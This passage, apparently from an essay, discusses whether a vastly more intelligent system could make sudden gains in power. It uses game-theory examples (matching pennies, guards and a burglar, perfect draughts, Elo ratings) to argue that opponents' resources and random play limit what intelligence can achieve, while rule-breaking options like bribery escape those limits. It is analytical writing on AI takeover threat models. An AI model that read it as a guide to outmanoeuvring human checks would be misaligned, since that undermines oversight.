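The post's author is uncertain how far privilege escalation can go. A system vastly more intelligent than its rivals might make sudden, enormous gains, perhaps by inventing technology that lets it do without existing institutions. But the author can't think of any individual who has made such a leap since people began to allocate resources by privilege. Humans did overtake other animals, but those animals hadn't locked up resources in this way, and sudden gains may get harder as people lock up more of the world. The author also suspects that political leaders underestimate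 what intelligence could do because they know keyholder power so well, and that self-taught outsiders overestimate it.

### What opponents can prevent

Some opponents can limit an agent however intelligent it is. In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the player who wants a match chooses heads with probability p, and the opponent tosses a fair coin. The chance of a match is

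p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

The answer is the same for every p. Varying p from round to round based on earlier tosses also makes no difference, because past tosses contain no information about the next one. However intelligent the player is, they can't win more than half the time on average.

Protecting oneself in this way takes hardly any intelligence, but a player who relies on the coin wins only half the time, even against someone who always chooses heads. A more observant player would notice this habit and win every round by choosing tails. If the opponent chooses heads 60 per cent of the time, a player who spots the bias can win 60 per cent of rounds in the same way. The opponent's mistakes therefore limit how much a player can gain from intelligence in this game.

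In other games, resources determine how much each side can guarantee. Suppose a burglar tries one of a museum's ten doors, and three guards can each watch one door. If the guards choose their doors at random, the burglar has a 70 per cent chance of getting in, whichever door the burglar tries. The burglar can also guarantee that 70 per cent chance by choosing at random, whichever three doors the guards watch. Neither side can improve its odds by thinking harder if the other chooses at random, but two more guards would cut the burglar's chance to 50 per cent.

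Perfect play can have the same effect without any randomness. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* mentions a program that plays provably correct draughts from the starting position. Draughts is a draw when both sides play correctly, so no opponent can beat that program, although a strong player can still beat a weak human.

These limits depend on the rules. Yudkowsky observes that in real life, snatching the opponent's queen off the board is creative rather than illegal. A player who glimpses the opponent's coin can win every round of matching pennies, and a burglar who bribes a guard no longer has to choose among ten doors at random. The mathematics applies only once we have listed everything that each side can see and do. Outside formal games, the main advantage of intelligence may be finding options that the opponent hasn't considered, though a careful opponent will look for such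 options too.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two sides can't both gain control in the first sense, reaching outcomes they prefer. If one chess player's average score against the other rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the other's must fall to 40. In the Elo rating system for chess, the expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76 per cent, even if both players improve by 500 points. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that the important factor in a conflict is how capable each side is with all the help available to it.

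The same isn't true of the other senses of control. A game of noughts and crosses between two beginners can end in a win for either side or a draw, while two perfect players always draw. Greater skill makes the outcome more predictable without giving either player a better result on average.

Many real conflicts are also not zero-sum. Two countries that would both lose from a war can both gain from a settlement, and greater intelligence on both sides might help them find one. But when they divide the gains, each can get a larger share only by leaving the other with less.
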